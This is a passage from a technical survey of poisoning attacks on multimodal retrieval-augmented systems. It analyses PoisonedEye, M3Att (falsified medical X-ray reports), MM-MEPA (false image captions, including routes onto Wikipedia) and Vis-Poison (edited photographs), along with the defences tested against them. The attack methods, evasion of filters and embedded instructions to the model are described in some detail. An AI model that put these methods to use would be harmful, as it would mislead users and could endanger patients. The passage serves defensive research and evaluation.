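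The study did not try a defence designed for hubs. Querybank normalisation keeps a bank of typical questions and checks how well each entry matches them in general. If the entry that ranks first for the user's question is also among the top results for at least one question in the bank, the system replaces its similarity score s with

s′ = e^(βs) / Σₖ e^(βpₖ)

where the pₖ are the entry's similarities to the bank questions closest to it, and β controls the strength of the correction. A hub is close to a great many bank questions, so the sum is large and its score falls. In Zhang, Suya and colleagues' test, this cut the share of queries for which the hub came first from 85% to 0%. The correct picture came first for 49.7% of queries, compared with 10.9% without the defence. Most defences make ordinary searches worse, but this one slightly improved them, since it also demotes natural hubs.

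It has two weaknesses. The system has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds an entry, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection that changes constantly. With a faster approximation, the hub ranked first for 3.3% of queries but still reached the top ten for 45%. In a pipeline with a reranker, the top ten may be enough for the attacker, because the full-access picture is also tuned to rank first after reranking.

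Normalisation would also do little against the local attack, because a picture that matches one question, or a few related ones, doesn't look like a hub. When the researchers aimed pictures at groups of similar captions, the pictures still ranked first 95% of the time with normalisation, down from 100% without it.

### A small collection and older models

The knowledge base in these experiments is small because it contains only the pictures and captions that belong to the test questions. Chen, Xu and colleagues count 230 image questions in their MultimodalQA test set, with one picture each, so a knowledge base built from them can't have more than 230 pictures, compared with 57,713 in the full MultimodalQA collection. For WebQA, with about 2,500 questions and one or two pictures for each, the limit is around 5,000, compared with 390,000 in the full set.

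A small collection makes the attack harder because the genuine entry is always present and easy to find. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' tests, CLIP alone ranked the right picture first for 85% of the MultimodalQA questions, so a false entry usually had to compete with it. A small collection also makes the attack easier, because there are very few other entries to outrank. A full encyclopedia might hold a dozen photographs of the same church, and any of them could rank above a generated one.

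Later work suggests that planted pictures are less likely to be retrieved first when they compete with more pictures. Liang and colleagues planted edited photographs among 1,000 ordinary pictures, and a CLIP retriever returned the planted one first for 89% of questions. With 30,000 ordinary pictures, the figure fell to 67%. The added pictures had no particular connection to the questions, and related ones would presumably have reduced it further. The evidence for the global attack is stronger for collections of moderate size, since the 85% result for hubs came from a collection of 5,000 pictures. Nobody has shown that one picture can be retrieved for most questions in a collection of millions.

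The choice of questions also favours the attacker. Ha and colleagues left out questions that the models could answer without retrieval, which removed about half. This is a sensible way to test retrieval, but it means that the false entry seldom had to override a correct answer that the model could already give. Users of a real system also ask questions of the excluded kind, and the attack's success rate on those could be lower.

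The generators came from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, which began in 2023. Current models have broader knowledge and read pictures much better, so they might recognize that a hub is irrelevant to the question. There is less reason to expect improvement against the local attack. Liang and colleagues tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with edited pictures that contradicted facts the models could state correctly on their own. On average, the models gave the false answer more than 60% of the time.

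## PoisonedEye and M3Att: attacks that do not know the exact question

Most of the attacks so far assume the attacker knows the user's question, and some assume the attacker also has the exact photograph. MRAG-Corrupter's mismatched pairs contain that photograph. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested five poisoning attacks on a multimodal system with InfoSeek, they gave all five the photograph from the target query. The natural objection is that a real attacker rarely knows the photograph, or even the exact wording of the question, in advance.

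Spa-VLM only partly resolves this objection, since its attacker works from other photographs of the same kind but still has to know the questions. PoisonedEye, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, includes a version that targets a whole class of queries. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe M3Att, an attack on medical systems, in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. M3Att uses no queries, but its attacker needs a sample of pictures like those in the knowledge base.

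### PoisonedEye: one entry for a query or a class

PoisonedEye appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Its basic version attacks one query with one poisoned entry. As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker builds an entry that meets one requirement for retrieval and one for generation. Ju and colleagues list PoisonedEye as an attack on fused search, where the picture and the text both affect the ranking.

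A single poisoned entry is at a disadvantage when the system retrieves several entries. MRAG-Corrupter's five pairs could fill all three places, but PoisonedEye's one entry has to share the generator's context with genuine ones. Its text may make up for this because it relies on an instruction to the model, which can change the answer without being more convincing than the true articles beside it. That instruction is also why a text filter blocked every PoisonedEye entry in a sampled test by Liang and colleagues.

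The class-wide version targets many related queries, such as all questions about photographs of churches. This may be another reason to use an instruction, since a command to give a fixed reply fits any question, while one passage can't state a believable false date for every church. MM-PoisonRAG's global attack uses one picture to target every query.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found PoisonedEye highly effective on several sets of queries, retrievers and vision-language models. Still, an attack can succeed less often when it targets a class of queries instead of a known query. A later image-only attack by Ju and colleagues succeeded 77.6% of the time on average when it targeted a known query and 51.6% when it used the same images for queries in a category.

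### Why the centre of a class is a good target

The attacker can aim at the centre of a class, which is the average of its query embeddings, rescaled to length 1. If q₁ to qₙ are the embeddings of n related queries, the centre is

c = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / ‖q₁ + … + qₙ‖

Suppose that a new query q has a similarity of b to this centre and that the poisoned entry v has a similarity of a. If all the embeddings have length 1, the similarity between the query and the entry is

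sim(q, v) = ab + √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the parts of q and v that remain after removing the direction of c. These remainders hold whatever is particular to each picture, such as the weather or the camera angle. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated remainders are nearly at right angles, so the last term is close to zero and the similarity is about ab.

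By the same reasoning, the query's similarity to an ordinary genuine member of the class is about b². The poisoned entry therefore outranks that member whenever it is closer to the centre than the genuine members are (a > b). The table gives invented values for three classes, with a = 0.95.

| Class | Query to centre | Query to an ordinary member | Query to poisoned entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
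| Moderately varied | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Very varied | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The poisoned entry has a higher similarity than the ordinary member in every row, but it must also score higher than the best genuine entry. If the knowledge base holds another photograph of the user's church with a similarity of 0.70, the poisoned entry ranks above that photograph in the first two classes and below it in the very varied one.

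In a nearly uniform class, the poisoned entry leads an ordinary member by only about 0.05, so in a collection with thousands of similar pictures, some genuine ones will beat it by chance. The attack should do best where members of a class have a lot in common but no genuine entry matches the query especially well.

It can also fail if the class contains two distinct groups. Suppose half of the church photographs show interiors, half show exteriors, and the two groups are unrelated. The overall centre then has a similarity of only about 0.71 to each group's centre. A query that scored 0.90 against its own group's centre would score about 0.64 against the overall centre. An attacker can avoid this by aiming at several centres, as Spa-VLM does, but that requires more entries.

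### M3Att: a sample of the collection instead of the question

M3Att attacks systems that use a picture to search medical images and their accompanying texts. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a sample of images from the same distribution as the knowledge base, and suggest that the attacker could collect it by using the system repeatedly.

The attacker sorts the sample into 40 clusters with k-means, the method Spa-VLM also uses, and averages the 50 pictures nearest each cluster's centre. For each average, the attacker then picks pictures close to it from a separate pool, perturbs each one briefly, and continues with the one that responds best. After 500 rounds of adjustment, each cluster has one poisoned picture. The 40 entries make up less than 1% of each collection tested.

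Spa-VLM disguises a picture from another category, while M3Att starts with a typical member of the cluster, so its perturbation has less distance to cover. The perturbation still matters, because the attack was clearly weaker when Yang and colleagues inserted the typical pictures without it. They call the changes imperceptible, although the DSPrompt team described the same limit of 16/255 as deliberately strong.

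The attack also has a black-box version, which makes small random changes to a picture and uses the resulting similarity scores to find the direction that raises them. Its poisoned entries were retrieved about as often as those of the white-box version. But the attacker needs a great many scores. If the batch size of 16 that Yang and colleagues report means 16 random changes per round, each tried in both directions, one picture takes 16,000 measurements and the full set takes 640,000. The computation took about three hours. An attacker who could run it privately on a copy of the encoder would also have the encoder's parameters, and so would not need the black-box version, while any other attacker would have to send the requests to someone else's service.

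### False reports that sound reasonable

Getting the picture retrieved does not settle the answer. Vision-language models already know a good deal of medicine, so they may reject or correct a report with an obvious error. Yang and colleagues therefore look for claims that a model is less sure about, and have GPT-5 rewrite genuine reports in three ways:

- **Severity:** the report describes the same kind of finding as more or less serious than it is.
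- **Diagnosis:** it names another disease that looks similar in the image and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema in place of viral pneumonia.
- **Recommendation:** it makes the follow-up more or less urgent than the finding warrants.

The altered report still broadly fits its picture, so a consistency check has little to detect. On the IU-XRay collection of chest X-rays, with CLIP as the retriever, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.6% of queries. Removing entries whose picture and text matched poorly reduced this to 29.9%. The filter had a larger effect when the system retrieved five entries, reducing the share of queries with at least one poisoned entry from 75.9% to 57.9%. Yang and colleagues describe the success rates as largely unchanged, which is fair for the first result but not for the top five.

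They also asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the false texts in a pool of 200. The annotators' F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are false with the share of false texts flagged, was 0.49 when 20 texts were false and 0.09 when two were. Most of that drop comes from having fewer false texts in the pool. A reader who always caught half of the false texts and wrongly flagged a tenth of the genuine ones would score 0.42 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Yang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the false texts are hard to spot, but the annotators may have been catching a fair share of them while also flagging many genuine ones. The annotators also saw only the texts, and a radiologist who had the X-ray as well might do better.

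### How much accuracy the systems lost

Yang and colleagues presented the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They used five public datasets. IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, while CRC100k, MHIST and PCam contain small microscope images of tissue. The generators were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and LLaVA-Med, a model trained for medicine. The retrievers were CLIP and two similar models, BGE-VL and SigLIP.

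M3Att has no target answer, so the measure of success is how much worse the system performs. For questions and image classification, the scores are adjusted for guessing:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table shows GPT-5's scores, where zero means no better than a guess and 100% means always right. The clean and poisoned columns are averages over CLIP and BGE-VL, and the last column covers only queries for which the system retrieved a poisoned entry. The system passed one entry to the generator in all of these tests.

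| Task | No retrieval | Clean collection | Poisoned collection | Poisoned entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 87.4% |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 50.0% |
| Multiple choice, IU-XRay | 84.4% | 94.2% | 88.0% | 76.3% |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7% | 81.2% | 71.3% | 44.4% |
| Tissue type, CRC100k | 45.4% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
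| Tissue type, MHIST | 31.4% | 69.2% | 48.8% | 30.0% |
| Tumour detection, PCam | 13.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 1.0% |

Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across all models and tasks; judging by their tables, these appear to be percentage points. The adjustment for guessing enlarges some of the losses. For example, GPT-5's adjusted score on the MIMIC-CXR yes/no questions fell from 73.2% to 65.1%, but its ordinary accuracy fell only from about 87% to 83%.

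The average drop of 8.78 points is modest mainly because most queries never retrieved a poisoned entry. On the IU-XRay yes/no questions, GPT-4o scored 89.6% with a clean collection and 61.5% when it received a poisoned entry, a drop of 28.1 points. If 32.6% of queries retrieved a poisoned entry, the overall score should be about 80.5%. The measured score with CLIP was 77.9%.

The attack's effect depended on how well the model could do the task without retrieval. On the IU-XRay yes/no questions, GPT-5 did about as well with a false report as with no report, so the attack only cancelled the benefit of retrieval. On CRC100k, GPT-5 gained the most from retrieval, but did no better than guessing when the retrieved entry was poisoned. It was poor at this task and apparently relied on the retrieved example.

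Some of the individual comparisons are unreliable because the main table averages clean scores over retrievers but lists poisoned scores separately for each retriever. Gemini 2.5 seems to improve under attack on one task, from 72.6% to 76.1%, probably because it already did better with CLIP than with BGE-VL before the attack. With SigLIP, for which the results include a clean score from the same retriever, GPT-5 lost an average of 5.7 points over all its tasks, including report writing, compared with 8.9 with the other two retrievers.

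These results only partly answer the exact-query objection, because an attacker who doesn't know any query can still do harm but gives up most of the control that the exact query provides. In MRAG-Corrupter, the attacker knew the photograph and wording of each question and could usually produce a chosen answer. M3Att's entries ranked first for about a third of IU-XRay queries, but it planted eight times as many entries as MRAG-Corrupter did per question, and the attacker could not choose which patients would be affected.

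M3Att's attacker also knew more about the queries than the term "query-agnostic" suggests. Each knowledge base came from the training part of a dataset and the queries from the test part of the same dataset, so a sample of the knowledge base closely resembled the queries. A hospital with different scanners or patients might send queries that lie further from the 40 centres.

### X-rays and encyclopedias

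Chest X-rays look much alike, which both helps and hinders M3Att. A picture near the centre of a cluster is close to many possible queries, so 40 poisoned entries can cover much of a collection. But thousands of genuine X-rays are also close to those queries, as in the nearly uniform class above. Yang and colleagues got near-complete coverage only when poisoned entries made up 8% of the collection.

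An encyclopedia's pictures are far more varied. Forty clusters would have to cover subjects as different as beetles and bridges, and the centre of a cluster of buildings could be far from any particular church. One percent of the 2 million articles in Encyclopedic-VQA would be 20,000 entries, too many to plant unnoticed. An attacker would do better to target one class, as in PoisonedEye, although the attack would then affect only that class. Neither approach has an established success rate on a live encyclopedia.

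Medical and encyclopedic collections also differ in what counts as the right entry. In the medical tests, the queries and the knowledge base contain different images, so the system never retrieves the patient's own report. It retrieves a similar patient's report as a guide, and a poisoned report only has to displace one of many that could serve. For a question about a church, one article holds the answer, and its photograph may match the user's much more closely than any entry near the centre of the class. This protects an encyclopedia only when the retriever finds that article, and EchoSight's picture search seldom ranked it first on Encyclopedic-VQA. On the other questions, a poisoned entry would mostly compete with pictures of other subjects, which it has a better chance of beating.

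Medical text is easier than encyclopedia text to falsify plausibly for many queries at once. Doctors can disagree about how serious a shadow on an X-ray is, and a slightly wrong judgement can mislead the system about many similar patients. Encyclopedia questions more often have one definite answer, and a false date for one church doesn't help an attacker falsify answers about other churches. But a model is less likely to have learned the date of an obscure church than the signs of pneumonia, so it is less likely to reject a false date.

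An encyclopedia is easier for an attacker to access than a medical collection. Anyone can download Wikipedia and study the distribution of its entries, whereas M3Att's attacker has to extract a sample from a medical system or find a similar public dataset. A hospital's collection, unlike Wikipedia, normally has no public upload page, so an attacker would need an insider, a breach or a poisoned outside source to add entries. Yang and colleagues assume that the poisoned entries are already in the collection and do not test any of these routes.

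A hospital can restrict who adds records, but a false medical report that gets in might last longer than a false claim on Wikipedia, where volunteers check changes. Staff who trust the records may have little reason to reread an old report that looks normal.

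## MM-MEPA: changing captions and leaving images alone

PoisonedEye, M3Att and most other attacks on image-text collections require the attacker to choose, generate or alter a picture. In March 2026, Edemacu and Shokri described MM-MEPA, which changes only an image's metadata, such as its caption, tags or description. They report success rates from 24.2% to 91% across 16 combinations of collection, retriever and generator.

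### A false caption for a genuine picture

In one example, the user asks what style of earrings the Indian singer P. Susheela is wearing. The collection holds a genuine photograph of her, and the attacker adds a caption that wrongly mentions stud earrings. The system retrieves the caption and repeats the claim, although the answer is visible in the photograph.

To write such captions, the attacker gives a language model a description of the picture, the question and the correct answer, and the model drafts several captions that contain a plausible wrong answer. Edemacu and Shokri treat the choice among captions as a constrained optimisation problem. The caption T should match the question t as closely as possible but still fit the picture I, which one can write as

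maximise sim(g(t), g(T)), subject to sim(f(I), g(T)) ≥ τ

The first part helps meet the retrieval condition, and the wrong answer in the caption is meant to meet the generation condition. The constraint keeps the caption from looking out of place beside its image. Edemacu and Shokri use a similarity threshold of 0.2, below which a check would flag the caption. Users of this system submit only text, so the attacker has to anticipate the question but not an image.

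### How much weight the caption needs

A hybrid score compares the typed question with both the picture and the caption. If w is the weight of the text, entry i scores

s(i) = (1 − w) · sim(g(t), f(Iᵢ)) + w · sim(g(t), g(Tᵢ))

Suppose that the best genuine entry has an image similarity of A and a text similarity of B, and that the entry with the false caption has similarities of a and b. The false entry ranks higher if

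(1 − w)a + wb > (1 − w)A + wB

If the false caption matches the question better than the genuine one does (b > B), rearranging gives the weight that the text must carry:

w > (A − a) / ((A − a) + (b − B))

The numerator is how much better the genuine entry's picture matches the question than the poisoned entry's picture does. If the two match equally well, the numerator is zero, and any positive text weight is enough for the poisoned entry to rank higher. In an invented example, the genuine entry has an image similarity of 0.30 and a text similarity of 0.60, and the false caption has a text similarity of 0.85.

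| Picture with the false caption | Image similarity | Text weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph | 0.30 | Above 0 |
| Another photograph of the subject | 0.27 | Above 0.11 |
| An unrelated photograph | 0.05 | Above 0.50 |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.25) ≈ 0.11.

The image similarities in the example are low because of the modality gap, which *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Even the right picture stays some distance from the question, so genuine pictures seldom have a large lead in similarity. The gap matters even more if a system stores captions and pictures as separate entries. *Fill the Gap* (2025) searched mixed collections of 2,500 pictures and 2,500 texts with CLIP and SigLIP, and in many tests a text query returned about 1,000 texts before the first picture.

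Some systems add the image and caption embeddings together before comparing them with the question. Cosine similarity then divides by the length of the sum, which is shorter when the two embeddings are less similar. With equal weights, reducing their similarity from 0.31 to 0.20 raises the score by about 4% if nothing else changes, so this design slightly favors captions that fit their images badly.

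Ju and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the attacker controls the picture but not the caption. They reused pictures tuned on InfoSeek to attack WebQA. When the stored captions had no weight in the search, at least one poisoned picture reached the top three for 85.3% to 98.5% of queries, depending on the retriever. When captions and pictures counted equally, the range fell to 17.9% to 27.3%.

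### Why text-only attacks failed elsewhere

PoisonedRAG's false texts almost never worked against the image search that Spa-VLM targets, and Liu and colleagues found text-only attacks weaker than their own on fused search. These results don't conflict with MM-MEPA's, because MM-MEPA changes text that is already attached to a matching picture. In the other tests, the false text had no matching picture to get it retrieved, as in the last row of the table. Under image search, w is zero, so no wording could make up for the missing picture.

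The attack could work even at w = 0 if someone edits the caption of the genuine entry instead of adding a new one. An image search would rank that entry as before, and the generator would receive the false caption. But the attack could succeed only when the system finds the genuine entry. EchoSight's image search missed the right article for about half of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions, so editing articles in place could affect at most the other half.

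### Results with four retrievers and two generators

Edemacu and Shokri used the image questions from MultimodalQA and WebQA and added one false caption per question. The system retrieved one entry per question on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA. They used CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA (a related model from Meta) as retrievers, and LLaVA and BLIP-2 (an open vision-language model from 2023) as generators.

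| Collection and retriever | Right picture retrieved before the attack | False caption retrieved | Success with BLIP-2 | Success with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 98% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
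| WebQA, FLAVA | 68% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The headline figure comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA, where the retriever found the right picture for only 15% of questions before the attack and BLIP-2 answered 29.1% correctly. Edemacu and Shokri link SigLIP's vulnerability to this weak retrieval. But SigLIP's retrieval was just as weak on WebQA, where it returned the false caption less often than any other retriever, so weak retrieval can't be the whole explanation. With the other retrievers, attack success ranged from 36.6% to 53.0% on MultimodalQA and from 51.6% to 66.7% on WebQA.

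Some of the counted successes can't be due to the attack. With SigLIP on WebQA, the system retrieved the false caption for 11.4% of questions, yet the success rate was about 25%. The measure counts an answer as a success if it appears in the false caption, whether or not the generator received that caption. Because the caption describes a real picture, it can easily share a colour or an object with an answer that the generator reached without seeing it.

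The same problem appears on MultimodalQA. The published percentages fit a success rate calculated over 202 questions and a retrieval rate calculated over 230. With CLIP and BLIP-2, those totals give 101 successes, although the retriever returned the false caption only 93 times. Running the clean system and counting how often its answers happen to appear in the false captions would measure this background rate.

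The loss of accuracy is a safer measure. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 31.3% for BLIP-2 and from 59.6% to 41.3% for LLaVA. On WebQA, it fell from 36.0% to 5.8% for BLIP-2 and from 38.3% to 7.9% for LLaVA. With SigLIP on WebQA, where the attack supposedly succeeded on a quarter of the questions, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points.

The WebQA losses are striking because the system often still retrieved the right picture. With CLIP, it retrieved that picture for 52.8% of questions and the false caption for 89.1%, so it retrieved both for at least 41.9%. Yet BLIP-2 answered only 5.8% of all questions correctly. Retrieving a second entry may have protected the answer against the local attack by Ha and colleagues, but it evidently doesn't always do so.

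The tests also differ from the edit they are meant to represent, because the original entry must have stayed in the collection alongside the false one. If the false caption had replaced the true one, the system would have retrieved the right picture and the false caption equally often, but the rates differ. If both entries used the same photograph, the calculation above implies that the one whose caption better matched the question ranked first. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the false caption ranked first only about four times in ten. Captions there are often just a name, which can closely match a question containing the same name.

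An editor who overwrites a caption removes the original, so it no longer competes with the altered one. CLIP found the right picture for 96% of the MultimodalQA questions before the attack, so a caption edited in place might reach the generator far more often than 40.4% of the time. The experiment may therefore understate the danger of editing a caption in place. However, its success measure overstates how often the generator followed the caption.

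### Whether the generator believes the caption or the picture

For a question about earrings, the generator could answer from the photograph and ignore the caption. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models on four visual tasks and found that they tend to follow the text when it contradicts the image, though this tendency was slightly weaker with larger language models. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour and Aminnaseri, 2025) found that models favoured text on simple questions but relied more on the image as questions became harder.

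Models differ greatly in whether they follow the text or the image when the two conflict. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a text and an image that supported different wrong answers. On one of their two datasets, in cases where the smaller of two LLaVA models consistently followed one source, it followed the text about 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image about 90% of the time on the same dataset, but only 52% to 60% on the other. Many of the models switched from one source to the other when the researchers reversed the order of the text and the image.

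MM-MEPA's results with LLaVA therefore come from a model family that is unusually likely to accept text as true. BLIP-2 gave an answer from the false caption more often than LLaVA in all eight comparisons. A newer model might do better on the earrings question, but Lee and colleagues used pictures of written passages rather than photographs, so their percentages don't apply directly here.

Better vision would help much less with facts that a picture doesn't show. If a caption gives a false construction date for a church, for example, nothing in the photograph contradicts it, and the generator can check the date only against its parametric knowledge. The questions in both of Edemacu and Shokri's collections are about things visible in the image. Most of the InfoSeek questions that Ju and colleagues sampled were about facts the image doesn't show, but nobody has tested MM-MEPA on them.

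### Paraphrasing and consistency checks

Edemacu and Shokri tested two defences, one of which was paraphrasing the questions. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, from 91.6% to 87.1% in the headline case. Retrieval hardly changed. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the system retrieved the false caption for 40.9% of the paraphrased questions and 40.4% of the originals. Paraphrasing also made the poisoned system slightly less accurate in most cases, so operators would gain little from it.

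The other defence measures how well each caption fits its picture. The false captions had nearly the same similarity scores as the genuine ones with all four retrievers, so no cut-off could separate them. The attack's constraint was designed to produce this similarity, which isn't hard when only a small detail is false. A caption that names the right singer and the wrong earrings still describes most of the photograph correctly. The result matters beyond this attack because most of the few defences that act on multimodal retrieval rely on consistency between image and text, as Liu and colleagues observe in *DSPrompt*.

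A single similarity score is a crude test, though. Edemacu and Shokri suggest comparing the caption with particular regions of the picture. This might reveal that the earrings are not studs, but it would still miss a false date or name. They also suggest running several retrievers and filtering out entries on which the retrievers disagree.

### Captions on an open encyclopedia

MM-MEPA suits a public wiki better than attacks that need a new picture. The attacker uploads no pictures and may need to edit only one caption per question. Software that looks for altered pixels or duplicate pictures doesn't detect the change. Wikipedia's dumps include article captions in the page text, so the estimated 6.5% chance of getting an edit into a dump applies fairly directly to captions.

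Volunteers review caption edits as they do other changes to an article. A reviewer can check a claim about earrings by looking at the photograph, but needs a source to check a date. The false claims that are easiest to get past a reviewer may therefore also be the ones a generator can't check against the picture.

Even a caption that survives review may never enter the collection. OVEN doesn't store captions, so a false caption in an article would have no effect on it. WebQA is more exposed because it stores a description with each image.

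The attack also fails if the system discards the supplied text and writes its own captions. A captioning model given the photograph of P. Susheela is unlikely to mention stud earrings. Ju and colleagues tested attacks that depend on malicious text on such a system, and they almost never worked. Liang and colleagues list MM-MEPA among the attacks that are less applicable when the text never reaches the generator. A false caption could still make the right picture harder to retrieve, but it couldn't give the generator the wrong answer.

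Both designs remove useful information along with the risk. A captioning model can describe a stone church with a dome, but it usually can't tell from the photograph when the church was built or who designed it. A system can do without human captions if it answers only from what is visible, but to answer encyclopedia questions it needs text from another source, which an attacker may also be able to edit.

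## Vis-Poison: images edited to show a false fact

In August 2026, Liang and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison a system that writes its own captions and answers from pictures alone, even though there is no text to falsify. Their attack, Vis-Poison, puts the false information in the picture. The attacker edits a genuine photograph of the subject to change the detail that answers the target query, then plants the edited copy. For example, the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester, are red, but the edited photograph shows black ones, so a user who asks about their colour may get the wrong answer.

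Vis-Poison changes what the picture shows instead of using perturbations, as other image-only attacks do, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever, captioner or generator. In collections of 30,000 pictures, the full attack succeeded on 40% to 65% of questions.

### Why a caption can miss the edit

The system captions each picture when it arrives, before anyone asks about it. A caption for the pub would probably mention the building and the street but not the downspouts. In caption search, a picture affects the ranking only through its caption, so an edit that leaves the caption unchanged leaves the score unchanged. But the generator receives the picture itself along with a question about the downspouts, so a detail too small for the caption can still decide the answer.

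Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster and a small vision-language model. They mapped the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the picture as it writes. The model attended to the whole picture when it wrote a caption, but to the feet when it was asked how many toes a rooster has. One picture isn't enough to establish how general the effect is, but Ju and colleagues also found that search and captioning depend on partly different regions of a picture.

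Text-to-image search compares the question with the embedding of the whole picture, which a small edit barely changes. Liang and colleagues compared 180 edited pictures with their originals. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.2 for 98.9% of pairs in text-to-image search and 88.3% in caption search. The unedited part of the photograph thus meets the retrieval condition, and the edit meets the generation condition. PoisonedRAG splits its poisoned texts into two parts to meet the same two conditions.

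### The experiment

The attacker makes each image in three steps. A vision-language model works out what would have to change for the wrong answer to be true, an image-editing model makes the change, and the vision-language model checks whether the result supports the wrong answer. The attacker can repeat these steps after a failure, but the experiments used only one attempt per question, which succeeded for 4,416 of 6,046 questions (73%).

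The questions came from WebQA, and each needed only one picture. The researchers used two open models to sort them by difficulty. A question was easy if both models answered it correctly and hard if both got it wrong, and the rest were discarded. The researchers then drew 70 easy and 70 hard questions for each of nine types of edit, for a total of 1,260 questions.

For each question, the researchers added one edited picture to a collection from COCO or Flickr30k, two sets of everyday photographs. They tried nine captioning models and three text-to-image retrievers. The system retrieved a single picture and passed it, without any text, to one of six generators: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and three open models. The table gives the lowest and highest results with 30,000 pictures.

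| Search and collection | Poisoned picture ranked first | Full attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 57.2% to 79.8% | 40.2% to 58.9% |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 67.0% to 88.0% | 47.1% to 65.4% |
| Text-to-image, COCO | 66.8% to 84.1% | 45.6% to 61.2% |
| Text-to-image, Flickr30k | 70.9% to 87.7% | 48.1% to 63.9% |

Most of the variation in success rates comes from the search. With captions on COCO, each of the six generators had a lowest success rate between 40% and 43% and a highest between 55% and 59%. The choice of captioner mattered more than the choice of generator. The poisoned picture ranked first for 57.2% of questions when Llama 4 Scout wrote the captions and for 79.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A better captioner apparently helps the attacker, probably because captions that identify the subject more precisely make any relevant picture easier to find.

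The two steps seem to fail almost independently. GPT-5.4 gave the target answer for 70.1% of the poisoned pictures when it received them directly. If the steps were independent, the full success rate with the best captioner on COCO would be 0.798 × 0.701, or about 56%. GPT-5.4's highest rate in that setting was 56.7%.

### Filling a gap and overriding knowledge

A success rate doesn't show whether the poisoned picture supplied an answer the model lacked or replaced one it already had. Liang and colleagues separate these cases by first asking each question without a picture. If a is the correct answer, a′ the target answer, I the genuine picture and I′ the poisoned one, they define three rates:

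override rate = P( G(t, I′) = a′, given that G(t) = a )

induction rate = P( G(t, I′) = a′, given that G(t) ≠ a )

help rate = P( G(t, I) = a, given that G(t) ≠ a )

The override rate covers questions the model answered correctly on its own. The other two rates cover questions it got wrong. One measures how often the poisoned picture misleads the model, and the other measures how often the genuine picture corrects it. The table shows averages over the six generators.

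| Measure | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no picture | 78.1% | 20.6% | 49.3% |
| Correct with the genuine picture | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Target answer with the poisoned picture | 63.3% | 76.4% | 69.8% |
| Override rate | 60.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% |

Poisoned pictures overrode a correct answer 62.4% of the time on average, and the rate was similar for all six models, from 59.6% to 65.1%. The average induction rate follows from the other figures. If it is x, then

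0.698 = 0.493 × 0.624 + 0.507 × x

and x is about 0.77. A model that could answer correctly on its own was therefore harder to mislead, but only by about 15 percentage points.

The induction rate probably overstates the effect of the poisoned pictures. Some questions have only two likely answers, such as whether a coin has an even or an odd number of stars. If the correct answer is "odd" and a model answers "even" without a picture, it has already given the target answer and can count as misled without changing it. The help rate is not inflated in this way, because a model must change its answer to count as helped. This could partly explain why, on hard questions, poisoned pictures misled the models more often than genuine pictures corrected them.

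The override rate avoids that problem, but it relies on a single correct answer, which may be a lucky guess and so easier to override than knowledge. In their study of conflicting evidence, Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it five times out of five. Lucky guesses should make up a larger share of the correct answers on hard questions, where the override rate was higher. The 60.6% for easy questions is therefore a better estimate of how often a picture overrides something the model knows.

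The generators also had instructions to answer based on the retrieved picture. A model that reports black downspouts has followed its instructions, and someone could have repainted them. For a question about a whole species, though, one odd photograph is weak evidence. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of how models handle recoloured objects, separates the two kinds of question by asking what colour an object is either "here" or "usually". Vis-Poison includes both kinds but doesn't report separate results for them.

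### Other evidence on pictures that contradict memory

Earlier research makes an override rate of around 60% plausible. Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) also edited WebQA pictures in *KOALA*, later retitled *SegSub*, changing the colour or shape of the object the question was about. The models they tested gave the original answer only about 20% of the time. Some of those original answers may be due to failed edits, since human raters found that only 76% of a sample of the edited pictures matched their new labels.

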